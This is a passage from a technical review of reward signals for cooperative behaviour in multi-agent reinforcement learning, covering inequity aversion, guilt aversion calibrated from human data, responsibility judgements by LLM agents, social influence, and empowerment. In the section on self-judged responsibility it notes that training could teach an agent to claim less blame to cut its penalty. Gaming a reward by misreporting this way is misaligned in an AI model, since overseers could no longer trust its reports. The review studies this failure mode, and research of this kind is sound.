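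B's payment would face the same problem. Once A has helped, B gains nothing by paying unless it expects to need A again, and A cannot rely on the payment unless B is bound to make it. A starving forager could not pay in advance either, because it cannot act.

### The case for payoff-based rewards

A designer who bases the signal on payoffs does not have to decide what counts as need, who is able to help or how much a helper can be expected to give up. The same inequity formula worked in both Clean Up and Harvest, but Collins acknowledges that the rules for implicit responsibility fit one foraging world. Such rules would be awkward in Clean Up, where no agent is helpless and apples can grow as long as enough agents clean, no matter which. A designer would have to decide how many agents should clean and which of them to hold responsible, whereas agents averse to earning more than others settled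 this themselves.

The ability test may also affect behaviour less than the table suggests. When B is out of reach, an inequity-averse A loses 2.7 whatever it does, so the loss does not affect which action is best. The loss can affect earlier choices, but often in a useful way. If A can stay close enough to help, the expected loss gives it a reason to do so, while the responsibility penalty does not.

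The avoidance example from the previous section shows the difference. The forager could gather food worth 4 near an agent in need or 3.5 elsewhere, and it lost 1 by helping. Suppose the help is worth 3 to the other agent, which otherwise has nothing.

| | Go near and help | Go near, walk past | Stay away |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Responsibility penalty of 2** | 3 | 2 | **3.5** |
| **Shared reward** | **6** | 4 | 3.5 |
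| **Inequity aversion** | **3** | 2.8 | 2.45 |

Both payoff-based rewards lead the forager to approach and help, because the other agent's payoff counts even if the forager stays away. A shared reward also gives the forager no reason to create an emergency just to relieve it, since the other agent's loss cancels out its recovery.

A partly shared reward can lead to the same choices that the responsibility penalty produced in the table. If B's payoff counts for half as much as A's own, A helps when helping lowers its own payoff only slightly (12 against 10.5) and frees the trapped agent (7.5 against 6), but refuses when helping would lower its payoff a lot (8 against 10.5). Any weight between 0.2 and about 0.86 gives the same three choices. An agent with a moderate elasticity in Deshmukh and Srinivasa's model would therefore behave in these cases as if it had a rule limiting how much it should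 give up to help.

The two approaches still differ when the benefit is unusually small or large. With a weight of one half, A would not give up 1 for B to gain 0.5, but it would give up 3 for B to gain 100. The responsibility penalty in the table would reverse both choices, provided B counted as needing help, because it limits how much A must give up and ignores how much B gains. The limit protects A from any single ruinous loss, but a long series of small losses could still add up.

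Payoff-based rewards require the agent to observe other agents' rewards, or to estimate them as Mohamed and colleagues' agents did. Those rewards must also reflect what matters to the other agents. In the foraging experiment they don't, because they count only the berries collected, so throwing a berry to a starving neighbour changes neither forager's reward on that step.

A shared reward would reflect the rescue only later, if the revived neighbour collected more berries. Inequity aversion would also depend on how many berries each forager had recently collected, so a healthy but unlucky forager could look as badly off as a starving one. The hand-written rules for the responsibility penalty use energy and health directly, which is information the payoffs leave out. A designer could instead have the foragers share a reward for staying healthy, but would still have to decide what counts as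 need.

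## Guilt as the signal, and how strong it should be

A guilt-averse agent estimates the payoff another agent expected. If the other agent receives less than that, the guilt-averse agent loses utility, and it loses more when the shortfall is larger.

The trust game in *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population* separates guilt aversion from inequity aversion. An investor sends up to $10 to a trustee, the experimenters multiply the money, and the trustee decides how much to return. The investor believes the multiplier is always four, but on half the trials it is two or six, and only the trustee knows. Suppose the investor sends $10 and expects $20 back, half of the $40 they believe the trustee received. A guilt-averse trustee returns $20 whether they received $60 or $20. An inequity-averse trustee returns half of what they received, which is $30 or $10. About 10% of trustees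 were mainly guilt-averse and 40% mainly inequity-averse. Another 40% were opportunists who followed whichever principle suited them.

### Modelling what another agent expects

Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, gave this preference to learning agents. Their main test was the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. One version had these payoffs:

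| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 40, 40 | 0, 30 |
| **First hunts hare** | 30, 0 | 20, 20 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag or for both to hunt hare. Hare is the safer choice for a hunter who is unsure what the other will do, so learners can easily settle on it.

The guilt-averse agent keeps two probabilities. One, p, is its estimate of how likely the other is to hunt stag. The other, q, is its estimate of how likely the other thinks *it* is to hunt stag. Because q is a belief about a belief, the agent needs some theory of mind, which is the ability to represent what others think. From p and q the agent works out the payoff that the other expects:

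φ = 40pq + 30q(1 − p) + 0 × p(1 − q) + 20(1 − p)(1 − q)

After the game it adds a guilt term to its own reward:

guilt = −θ × max(0, φ − the other's actual payoff)

The guilt sensitivity θ sets how much each unit of disappointment counts. If p and q are both 0.5, then φ is 22.5. If both hunt hare, the other gets 20, which is 2.5 less than φ, so the agent loses 2.5θ. If the agent hunts hare while the other hunts stag, the other gets 0 and the agent loses 22.5θ.

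The agent then learns what kind of policy each agent followed and updates its beliefs. It moves q towards 1 if it hunted stag, and towards 0 if it hunted hare. It moves p towards whichever choice would give the other agent a higher payoff given q. With these payoffs, that choice is stag when q is above two thirds. The agent takes larger steps when it has been predicting the other agent's choices well.

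With enough guilt, hunting hare together is no longer an equilibrium. Suppose the other hunts hare. By switching from hare to stag, the agent gives up 20 but raises the other's payoff from 20 to 30. If φ is 22.5, this saves it 2.5θ, so switching is worthwhile once θ is above 8. In general φ has to be above 20, and Nguyen and colleagues' condition for these payoffs becomes

θ > 20 / (min(φ, 30) − 20)

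When only one hunter goes for the stag, the pair gets 30 in total instead of 40. This need not last, because once one hunter reliably goes for the stag, the other does best to join in, whether or not it feels guilt.

Nguyen and colleagues set θ to 200 in this test, so φ only had to exceed 20.1. If p and q are equal, both must be slightly above one third. When φ is 20 or less, hunting hare together disappoints nobody, so no value of θ can make the agents stop. They first have to raise each other's expectations through chance acts of cooperation.

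### What guilt-averse agents learned

Nguyen and colleagues started pairs of agents with different probabilities of cooperating and let them play for 500 steps. Agents that updated q cooperated more than guilt-averse agents whose q stayed fixed, especially when both started out unlikely to cooperate. The researchers also tested groups in which agents were paired randomly and played for smaller payoffs. Groups of guilt-averse agents did better than groups using a version of the Pavlov strategy, and a single guilt-averse agent raised the rewards of a small Pavlov group.

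In a second environment, the hunters moved around a four-by-four grid with a moving stag and stationary hares. Catching the stag together earned each hunter 4, catching hares at the same time earned each 2, and a hunter that caught a hare alone got 3 while the other got nothing. Selfish learners failed to cooperate whether they started near the stag or near the hares, but inequity-averse and guilt-averse agents learned to cooperate from both positions. These two types performed about equally well when they started near the stag. Guilt-averse agents learned faster than inequity-averse ones when they started near the hares, and those that updated q were the fastest. The size of that advantage presumably depends on the weights of the two preferences as well as their form.

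The last environment was an island where an agent could collect treasure worth 10 by itself or attack a beast worth 300, which was safer to do with others. The researchers added guilt to agents that already had an intrinsic reward for exploring in ways that influence their teammates. Adding guilt helped pairs discover the joint attack sooner, and it also helped a team of four.

All these games already reward an agent for cooperating with a cooperative partner, and the signal helped learners find that cooperation, as it did in the foraging experiment. The food-sharing dilemma from the background section would be a harder test. If the partner expects 2, the payoff when both share, a θ above one half makes sharing the better choice whatever the partner does, which leaves the agent open to exploitation. If the partner expects both to keep their food, it expects 0 and gets 0, so keeping causes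 no guilt and mutual keeping remains an equilibrium however large θ is.

The agents also had a good deal of help. They were told what reward the other agent would get from each combination of choices and, at the end of every episode, whether the other had followed a cooperative policy. On the island, "cooperative" meant having attacked the beast at least once. Someone has to write such a definition for each new environment, much as Collins and colleagues had to write rules for need and ability.

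### Disappointed expectations and missed chances

The responsibility penalty applies when an agent misses a chance to help, while guilt applies when another agent gets less than it expected. The two signals agree when a forager could feed a neighbour that expects food from it, but they differ in other cases.

| Situation | Guilt | Responsibility penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour expects food, and the forager could spare it but walks on | Yes | Yes |
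| The neighbour expects nothing, and the forager could spare food but walks on | No | Yes |
| The neighbour expects food, but the forager has none to spare | Yes | No |
| The forager helps, but the neighbour's own choices leave it worse off than it expected | Yes | No |

The case in the last row can happen in the Stag Hunt. If p and q are both 0.9, φ is 35.3. If the agent hunts stag while its partner hunts hare, the agent gets nothing and its partner gets 30. The formula still penalizes the agent for the shortfall of 5.3, although the agent did its part and its partner caused the shortfall. With a θ of 200, the penalty is 1,060.

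Guilt can also fade with repeated neglect. Suppose food is worth 3 to a neighbour that would otherwise get nothing, giving it lowers the forager's reward by 1, and θ is 1. If the forager thinks its neighbour is 80% sure of being fed, φ is 2.4, so the penalty for neglect is larger than the loss from helping. Now suppose the forager walks past anyway while exploring, and each time it halves its estimate of how sure the neighbour is. After one lapse, the penalty for neglect is 1.2. After two, it is 0.6, which is less than the loss from helping, so the forager no longer has a reason to help. The responsibility penalty would stay the same however often the forager had neglected its neighbour.

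Human guilt aversion has a similar gap. In *Measuring the Willingness to Pay to Avoid Guilt*, Bellemare, Sebald and Strobel (2010) had nearly 2,000 members of a Dutch survey panel play a four-player game. Player A either ended the game with fixed payoffs or let player B choose between two divisions of money. Players C and D made no choices, but their payoffs depended on what A and B chose. B players would give up money to avoid letting down A, who had relied on them, but the study found no evidence that they would pay to avoid letting down C or D. A helpless forager that has made no choice is in a similar position to C and D.

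It is also unclear how often guilt aversion explains apparently trustworthy behaviour. Stringhi's *Guilt and Fairness* (2026) used a trust game in which doubling the trustor's initial allocation should have opposite effects on guilt-averse and inequity-averse trustees. The proportion of trustees who shared fell from 44.1% to 20.3%, as inequity aversion predicts. The responsibility penalty may also be closer to shame than to guilt or regret, the emotions Collins compares it to. In *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* (2025), the amount of harm done had a stronger effect on people's guilt, while their responsibility for it had a stronger effect on their shame.

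### A guilt weight taken from people

Whichever signal designers choose, they must also decide how strong to make it. Nguyen and colleagues used 200 in one test, and Collins and colleagues used a penalty equal to the reward for nine berries. Both values are arbitrary, and choosing a larger one doesn't stop an agent from avoiding others in need. In August 2026, Mehta and Shah proposed measuring the signal's strength in people instead of choosing it by hand.

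Their data came from a brain-imaging experiment that Gädeke, Willems and colleagues (2026) describe in *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*. Participants chose repeatedly between a guaranteed amount of money and a lottery that was equally likely to pay a high or a low amount. Sometimes they chose only for themselves, sometimes for themselves and a partner, and sometimes the partner chose for both. When either player took the lottery for both, the program drew each player's outcome separately, so one could get the high amount and the other the low one. Every few trials, the participants rated how happy they were. The partner was an experimenter they had met over a friendly drawing game, but an algorithm secretly made the partner's choices.

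When the partner got a low outcome from a lottery, participants were less happy if they had chosen the lottery themselves than if the partner had chosen it. Gädeke and colleagues interpret this difference as guilt, but they did not ask participants what they felt, and they accept that it could have been empathy or a sense of failure.

Mehta and Shah used the records of 40 participants. They divided each session into the stretches between one happiness rating and the next, and counted how often each type of outcome occurred in each stretch. They then fitted a linear regression:

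change in happiness = constant + Σ βⱼ × (number of outcomes of type j) + participant's own constant + error

Each coefficient βⱼ estimates how much one outcome of that type changes a participant's happiness. The guilt weight is the difference between two of them:

w = β(partner loses, partner chose) − β(partner loses, participant chose)

The result was 1.118. Mehta and Shah put this number into a simulated version of the task, in which two agents take turns choosing between the safe payment and the lottery for 20 rounds. When the chooser picks the lottery, its reward is

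(own payoff − w × partner's shortfall) / 30

where the shortfall is how far the partner's payoff falls below the lottery's average, or zero if the partner does well. The other agent receives its own payoff divided by 30, with no penalty. This version of guilt needs no theory of mind, because the lottery's average stands in for what the partner expected. It also includes an element of responsibility, since only the agent that made the choice can incur it.

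Mehta and Shah trained one pair of agents at each of four weights for 20,000 episodes, then tested each pair for another 1,000. They measured social welfare by total return.

| Guilt weight | Safe choices | Total return | Gap between the agents' returns | Total guilt penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 0.101 | 22.7 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 0.5 (arbitrary constant) | 0.150 | 20.4 | 2.20 | 2.15 |
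| 1 (full shortfall) | 0.398 | 20.1 | 1.78 | 3.11 |
| 1.118 (from human data) | 0.459 | 18.4 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| People choosing for two | 0.484 | – | – | – |

The agents with the human-derived weight came closest to the human rate of safe choices. Mehta and Shah conclude that human data can set the size of a social penalty better than a designer's guess. They report the match as a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. By this measure, the agents with the human-derived weight were about 13 times closer to people than agents with a weight of 1. Their gaps from the human rate were 2.5 and 8.6 percentage points, a ratio of about 3.4. KL divergence makes the advantage look larger because, for small gaps, it grows roughly with the square of the gap.

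### Whether the human data set the weight

The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −13 to 16, and the one-sided p-value is 0.44. The data are compatible with no guilt, with a preference for seeing the partner lose, and with guilt many times stronger than the agents had. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the weight isn't statistically significant and call it a prior, meaning a starting assumption. But with this much uncertainty, there is little reason to prefer 1.118 to 0.5 or 5.

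The uncertainty comes more from this way of estimating the effect than from the lack of an effect. Gädeke and colleagues also standardised each person's happiness ratings from the same imaging experiment and looked specifically at those that followed lotteries. They found that the effect of the partner's outcome on happiness depended on who had chosen (p = 0.0045), as it had in an earlier group of 40 people.

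A more precise estimate would still have the wrong units. The regression measures guilt in happiness points (on a scale from 0 to 100) per bad outcome. The agents' reward formula uses the same number as units of the chooser's payoff per unit of the partner's shortfall. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have produced a weight of 0.112, and the agents would presumably have behaved almost selfishly. To convert the units, Mehta and Shah would have needed to divide the guilt estimate by the happiness participants got from a unit of their own money.

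Bellemare and colleagues estimate that people give up between 0.40 and 0.80 euros to avoid letting another person down by one euro, which corresponds to a guilt weight of 0.40 to 0.80. The estimate doubled when they took people's stated beliefs about others' expectations at face value, because those beliefs were correlated with how guilt-averse people were. In the lottery task, a weight in this range would probably give a rate of safe choices between 0.15 and 0.40, which is further from the human rate than the results with weights of 1 or 1.118. This suggests that a weight can match people's choices without matching their guilt, though the games are different, so 0.40 to 0.80 may not be right for the lottery.

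The four pairs' choices can be explained without any special property of 1.118. The high and low payments are typically about 15 above and below the lottery's average, and the partner gets the low one half the time, so choosing the lottery carries an average penalty of about 7.5w before the division by 30. The agent should take the lottery only if its average exceeds the safe payment by more than that, which is 3.75 at a weight of 0.5, 7.5 at a weight of 1 and about 8.4 at 1.118. The rate of safe choices rises by about 0.066 for each extra unit of this margin between weights of 0.5 and 1, and by about 0.069 between 1 and 1.118. The calibrated agents therefore fall about where a smooth curve through the other results would put them. By the same trend, a designer who tried several values would have found that a weight of about 1.17 matched people exactly.

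Mehta and Shah also trained each version only once, with a single random seed. Testing on 1,000 episodes gives a precise rate for each trained pair, but doesn't show how much the rate would change if they trained the pair again. The 0.061 difference in rate between weights of 1 and 1.118 could be partly due to chance in training.

### Matching people and doing good

The human rate of safe choices, 0.484, may have little to do with guilt. In the imaging experiment, people took the lottery about as often when choosing for two as when choosing only for themselves (p = 0.82). In the earlier group, they were slightly more cautious when choosing for two, but Gädeke and colleagues do not consider the evidence for a difference strong. If the partner's presence hardly changed people's choices, the rate mostly reflects their ordinary attitude to risk and the lotteries on offer. The agents also faced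 slightly different lotteries, because Mehta and Shah drew the safe payments and the lottery averages from their separate distributions in the human data.

An agent could even match people while ignoring its partner, by subtracting 1.118 times its *own* shortfall. Both players face the same odds, so the average penalty on each lottery would stay the same, and so would the best choices. This task therefore can't distinguish the guilty agents from an agent that is merely cautious in this way. To tell them apart, Mehta and Shah would need a situation in which the partner's risk differs from the chooser's, or would have to check whether their agents take more risks when they choose only for themselves.

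The calibrated pair's total return was 18.4, 19% lower than the selfish pair's 22.7. The paper does not say whether these totals already include the guilt penalty. If they do, adding it back gives payoffs of about 22.5, 23.2 and 21.3 for the three guilty pairs, which puts the calibrated pair 6% below the selfish pair. Either way, the calibrated pair did worst.

The loss occurs because the penalty counts the partner's bad luck but not its good luck. Suppose an agent chooses between a lottery that pays each player either 0 or 30, with an average of 15, and a safe payment of 7 each. A selfish agent takes the lottery, and so do agents with guilt weights of 0.5 and 1, which value it at 11.25 and 7.5. An agent with a weight of 1.118 values it at only about 6.6, so it chooses the safe payment, which leaves both itself and its partner 8 worse off on average.

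A partner who strongly dislikes risk might still prefer the safe payment, and the guilty agents did end up with more equal returns. Mehta and Shah accept that a designer who looked only at welfare would choose the selfish agents, and argue that this is why human choice should be a separate target. Matching human choice is a reasonable aim for an agent that should behave as people do, but it doesn't support using human guilt to make agents more helpful. A designer who wants more helpful agents would have to set the weight on guilt by its effect on the agents it is supposed to help.

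### Judging one's own responsibility

People also explicitly judge how responsible they are, and these judgements are related to how they treat others. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, November 2026) compared such judgements in 764 people and 800 agents run by a large language model.

Both groups played a foraging game in pairs. Each player chose one of nine locations, and those with more food carried a higher risk of attack by a predator. The pair then foraged at the midpoint of their two choices and shared the outcome equally. Afterwards each player rated its own share of the credit or blame on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. Okada and colleagues used the choices to estimate how much weight each player gave to its partner's preference. The average weight was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for the agents.

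On average, people claimed 0.081 more credit for successes than blame for failures. Those who gave more weight to their partner showed less of this bias (r = −0.25). This modest correlation accounts for about 6% of the variation between people and shrinks to −0.13 after controlling for how far apart the partners' choices were.

The agents had a smaller bias (0.031) and a weaker correlation (−0.15), which shrank to −0.04 after the same control and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Okada and colleagues describe the agents' judgements as decoupled from their willingness to compromise. The evidence that people and agents differ is less clear. After the control, the difference between the two correlations narrowly missed significance (p = 0.063), though another analysis found a weaker link in the agents (p = 0.011). The agents also chose the middle of the scale on 74% of trials, which leaves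 little variation for anything to correlate with. All ran on one model, Llama-3.3-70B, with written personalities that made them more or less cautious, so newer models might behave differently.

People also tied blame for an attack more closely to who had taken the bigger risk than they tied credit for a success. The agents did the reverse. The more cautious person in a pair claimed 47% of the credit but accepted only 30% of the blame, while the more cautious agent took 43% of each.

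These results are a reason not to scale an agent's penalty by how responsible it says it was. With agents like these, the penalty would usually be the same whatever they had done, and after failures, when it matters most, it would depend least on their choices. Training could also teach an agent to accept less blame, since that would reduce its penalty, without making it any more helpful. The measure of responsibility therefore needs to come from something the agent can't change just by giving a different answer, such as what its actions could have done for the other agent.

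## Estimating what an agent is able to affect

The hand-written rules for who can help whom work only in the foraging world. An agent would not need these rules if it could estimate its own effect on others, from experience or from a model of its environment. Researchers have developed several ways to make such estimates, mostly for purposes other than responsibility, and these methods differ in what they count as an effect.

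### Changing what others do

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for changing other agents' actions. At each step, agent k considers the actions it could have taken instead and predicts how each other agent j would have responded. Its influence reward is

cₖ = Σ KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

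where the sum runs over the other agents. The first distribution gives the probabilities of j's actions after what k actually did. The second averages over everything k might have done, weighted by how likely k was to do it. The KL divergence between them is large when k's action made j behave unusually. The agent then learns from a weighted sum of this reward and its extrinsic reward.

In the first experiments, the program read j's policy directly. Later, Jaques and colleagues gave each agent a neural network that learns to predict the others' actions. An agent with this network has to see what the others do but, unlike an inequity-averse agent, doesn't have to see their rewards.

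One of their tests resembles the trapped robot. One agent starts inside a closed box, and another can open the box or eat apples, which never run out. Trained selfish agents never opened the box. Agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes, usually within the first few steps.

They also trained groups of five in Clean Up and Harvest, and compared the groups' total rewards with published results for inequity aversion.

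| | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, reading others' policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, predicting others' actions | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward beat selfish learning, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. The scores come from the best settings found in a search, and for Harvest the researchers dropped runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples. In Clean Up, one influential agent moved only when it was going after an apple, so agents that could not see the orchard could tell from its movements whether apples had grown.

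The formula does not measure how well the other agent fares. Suppose j tries to walk through a door with probability 0.9 after k opens it and 0.1 after k shuts it. If k opens and shuts the door equally often, k earns 0.53 bits of influence for either action. If k opens the door nine times out of ten, it earns 0.04 bits for opening and 1.79 for shutting, because shutting the door changes j's usual behaviour more. If k always opens the door, it earns nothing. The reward can therefore discourage steady help. The box test did not expose this problem because its special action could only free the other agent.

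Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could influence others in non-cooperative ways. They argue that influence through messages is safer, because the listener learns only from its own extrinsic reward and can ignore messages that don't help it. Agents that were more influenced by messages tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Clean Up and 0.34 in Harvest. The researchers add that this may depend on agents meeting repeatedly, so that listeners would learn to ignore a misleading speaker. The argument does not extend to physical influence, such as locking a door, because the affected agent cannot ignore it.

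### Changing what happens to others

A helper can also change another agent's situation without changing its next action. Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure the effect of agent i's action on agent j's next state:

CIᵢⱼ = I(Sⱼ′ ; Aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits we would learn about j's next state from knowing i's action. It is zero if i's action doesn't change the probabilities of j's possible next states.

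The program calculates this measure as if i chose uniformly at random among its actions, instead of following its own policy. In the door example, if the two actions fully determine whether j gets through, the measure is 1 bit even for an agent that always opens the door. The measure describes the agent's situation, not the action it takes. This makes it similar to the second condition for implicit responsibility, the capability to influence. A robot moving towards another one nearby has a large influence on it, while a distant robot has almost none.

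Du and colleagues add the sum of these influences, multiplied by a small weight, to a reward that the whole team shares. They use neural networks to estimate the influence from recorded experience. They tested the method on three kinds of task, in which agents chased prey, spread out to separate landmarks, or spaced themselves along a line. In all three, it did better than the method of Jaques and colleagues, and about as well as the strongest alternative or better. A weight of 0.01 worked best of the five they tried. Performance fell when they used actions from past experience instead of uniformly random ones.

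All of these tasks were fully cooperative, so an agent that used its position to obstruct a teammate would have reduced its own reward. The shared reward therefore gave agents a reason to use their influence to help. In a mixed-motive game, an agent beside the door's switch would receive the same influence bonus whether it let its neighbour out or kept it in.

### The world without a fellow agent

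Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023), in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe their method, EMuReL, in terms of "social responsibility". Each agent estimates how different its surroundings would be if one of its fellows had been absent. Agent k's estimate of j's environmental impact is

dₖⱼ = ½ ‖ φ̂(with j) − φ̂(without j) ‖²

rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Here φ̂ is a neural network's prediction of the main features of k's current view, given the previous view and everyone's actions. To remove j, the program sets the network's weights for j's action to zero. Absence differs from standing still, because an agent that stands still can block a path. But the network trains only on worlds in which every agent is present, so nothing checks its predictions for a world without one of them.

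The agent then applies inequity aversion, after multiplying each fellow's reward by that fellow's impact. In Clean Up, Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi used only the penalty for being ahead:

iₖ = −[β/(N − 1)] Σ max(wₖ − dₖⱼwⱼ, 0)

where wₖ and wⱼ are the smoothed rewards that ordinary inequity aversion compares. Suppose k's smoothed reward is 10. One fellow has 4 and cleans the river, with an impact of 0.9. The other has 10 and only picks apples, with an impact of 0.2. Ordinary inequity aversion finds a gap of 6 with the cleaner and none with the picker. The scaled gaps are 10 − 3.6 = 6.4 and 10 − 2 = 8, so k now penalises itself more on account of the rich free rider than on account of the poor cleaner.

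This is an odd kind of responsibility, because the counterfactual is about what the other agent did, and the formula does not include k's own ability to change anything. A helpless forager has almost no impact on its surroundings, so every neighbour would lose about the same share of its smoothed reward because of it, whether or not that neighbour had a berry to spare. To estimate its own responsibility, k would have to remove itself from the prediction, or replace its action with another, and see what changed for j.

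Impact also measures the size of a change, not whether the change is good. Cleaning counts as the most impactful behaviour in Clean Up because it alters the river and makes apples grow, but an agent that picked every apple in an orchard could also have a high impact.

In Clean Up, groups trained with EMuReL earned an average total reward of 663. Groups with the influence reward earned 554, selfish groups 484 and inequity-averse groups 432. These averages come from 13 of 15 runs per method. In one of the last episodes, a single agent did the cleaning, walking a loop along the river and back through the orchard, while the others picked apples. In Harvest, EMuReL groups earned 686 and selfish groups 622 with one learning algorithm, but all four methods did about equally well with another.

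The advantage over inequity aversion may have a simpler explanation than the impact estimate. Since d is never above 1, multiplying by it can only widen the gap between k's reward and a fellow's positive reward. With β at 0.05 for both methods, EMuReL agents therefore faced a larger penalty for the same apples. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi report that every key component of their method contributed to its performance, but running ordinary inequity aversion with a larger β would test this explanation directly. Inequity aversion also did worse than selfish learning here, which is strange because it had brought a large improvement in the original experiments. The researchers did not tune the settings for any method, and each run took 10 to 28 days.

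### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its future. It treats the agent's actions as messages and the state that follows as what arrives at the other end of a noisy line. An agent's empowerment in state s is the capacity of that line, the most information its actions could carry:

E(s) = max I(S′ ; A | s)

The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do rather than what it usually does. For a look-ahead of n steps, A becomes a sequence of n actions and S′ becomes the state after the last action.

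If actions have deterministic outcomes, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. A forager in an open part of the grid can move to four neighbouring cells or stay put, so its one-step empowerment over its position is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach three positions, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits. A helpless forager can reach only one position, so its empowerment is 0 bits.

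Noise reduces empowerment. A robot with a reliable door button has 1 bit of control over the door. If the button works only 80% of the time, the robot's control falls to 0.62 bits, because a closed door could mean either that the robot did not press the button or that the button failed.

Death reduces an agent's empowerment to zero, since no action makes any difference afterwards. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*, suggest that care for others could grow out of this, because a mortal agent that seeks lasting control may come to support others who will outlive it. They offer this as a theory and ran no experiments.

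### Companions and adversaries

The same calculation can connect one agent's actions to another agent's future. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, used it in 2016 to control a companion in a simple dungeon game. The companion chooses the action that maximises

0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.2 × its own + 0.3 × transfer empowerment

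Transfer empowerment measures how much the companion's actions can affect what the player will perceive, expressed as a channel capacity. It gives the companion a reason to stay where it could help, even before the player needs help. The responsibility penalty can teach an agent to keep away from others in need, and adding a term like transfer empowerment might offset this.

In one scenario, an enemy is about to shoot the player, and the companion has no explicit rule about protecting the player. The player's empowerment would fall to zero if the player died, and it is highest when the companion either faces the enemy at close range, ready to shoot, or steps into the line of fire.

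Empowerment did not reflect the danger when the player had enough health to survive until the end of the look-ahead, because a wounded player could move as freely as a healthy one. Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this by having the companion assume that a character's actions fail more often as its health falls, so a character with half its health left would fail in half its actions.

Two years later, *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) used the same policy with one sign reversed. The player's empowerment had a weight of −0.5, which turned the companion into an adversary that hunted the player. The weight on transfer empowerment stayed positive, at 0.1, because an agent must be able to affect the player to either help or harm them.

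### Giving another agent more choice

Calculating another agent's empowerment requires knowing what actions it has and being able to simulate their results. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, looked for a substitute that a helper could learn by watching. They reward the helper for the choice open to another agent, the leader, and define choice in three ways:

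- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can reach within n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, which also takes account of how likely each state is.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

The helper does not need to know the leader's goal, on the theory that having more options is useful for most goals.

In a door test, the leader could reach its apple only while the helper stood on a switch. With a long look-ahead and enough weight on the future, the helper learned to stand there. In a second test, the apple lay at the end of a corridor and the leader needed no help. A helper with a short look-ahead blocked the entrance, because the leader would have few choices in a dead end. The helper had correctly learned how to control where the leader went, but misjudged what was good for the leader. An earlier empowerment-based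 assistant had the same problem. It opened the door at only one of the three look-aheads tested, and at that setting it blocked the corridor.

Franzmeyer and colleagues then used immediate choice in two larger environments. In a foraging game where two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, the helper did about as well as one trained directly on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's reward, perhaps because they received a useful signal at every step rather than only when someone caught the leader. But in both games the program read the leader's policy directly, so these results don't show that a helper could have estimated the policy by watching the leader.

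High immediate choice can also reflect indecision rather than freedom. A leader equally likely to take any of five actions has 2.32 bits of choice, but this falls to 0.32 bits if it spots a berry and heads for it with probability 0.96, with 0.01 for each other action. A helper that considered only immediate choice would therefore have a reason to hide the berry.

Increasing one agent's control can reduce another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to increase a user's empowerment in small grid worlds containing a bystander with goals of its own. The assistants could move boxes that blocked the way. Yang and colleagues measured the bystander's loss as

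D = (bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant) − (its empowerment with the trained assistant)

with both terms summed over an episode. A reference assistant might, for example, act at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in between 27% and 96% of the generated worlds. A more capable assistant did not always do more damage, and the rate changed sharply with the assistant's objective even when the layouts stayed the same. An agent that estimates its effect on only one neighbour can therefore harm others without registering it.

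### Empowerment when everyone acts

When several agents act at once, each one's actions disturb the others' control. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, by Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), treats these disturbances as extra noise on each agent's line. For an agent that controls a single quantity, such as its own angle, their approximation reduces to

E = ½ log₂[1 + signal / (noise + interference)]

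With a signal of 3 and noise of 1, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. If another agent's actions add 2 units of interference, its empowerment falls to half a bit. Each agent's best way of acting depends on how the others act, so the program adjusts the agents in turn until none can increase its empowerment by changing only its own way of acting.

Shah and colleagues compared egoistic agents, which maximise their own empowerment, with altruistic ones, which maximise another's. In one test, two agents each drove a pendulum, and an elastic cord joined the pendulums' tips. When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the strong one held its own pendulum upright and restrained the weak one's. Egoistic agents of similar strength could both get their pendulums upright. An altruistic partner enabled the other agent to get its pendulum upright over a much wider range of strengths than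 an egoistic one did.

In a simulated flock of 100, when all the others acted altruistically by maximising one leader's empowerment, the leader gained the freedom to move against the flock, but the rest gave up their own freedom to choose a direction. In both tests, the researchers had to specify whom an altruist should help, and the altruist did not consider whether that agent needed anything.

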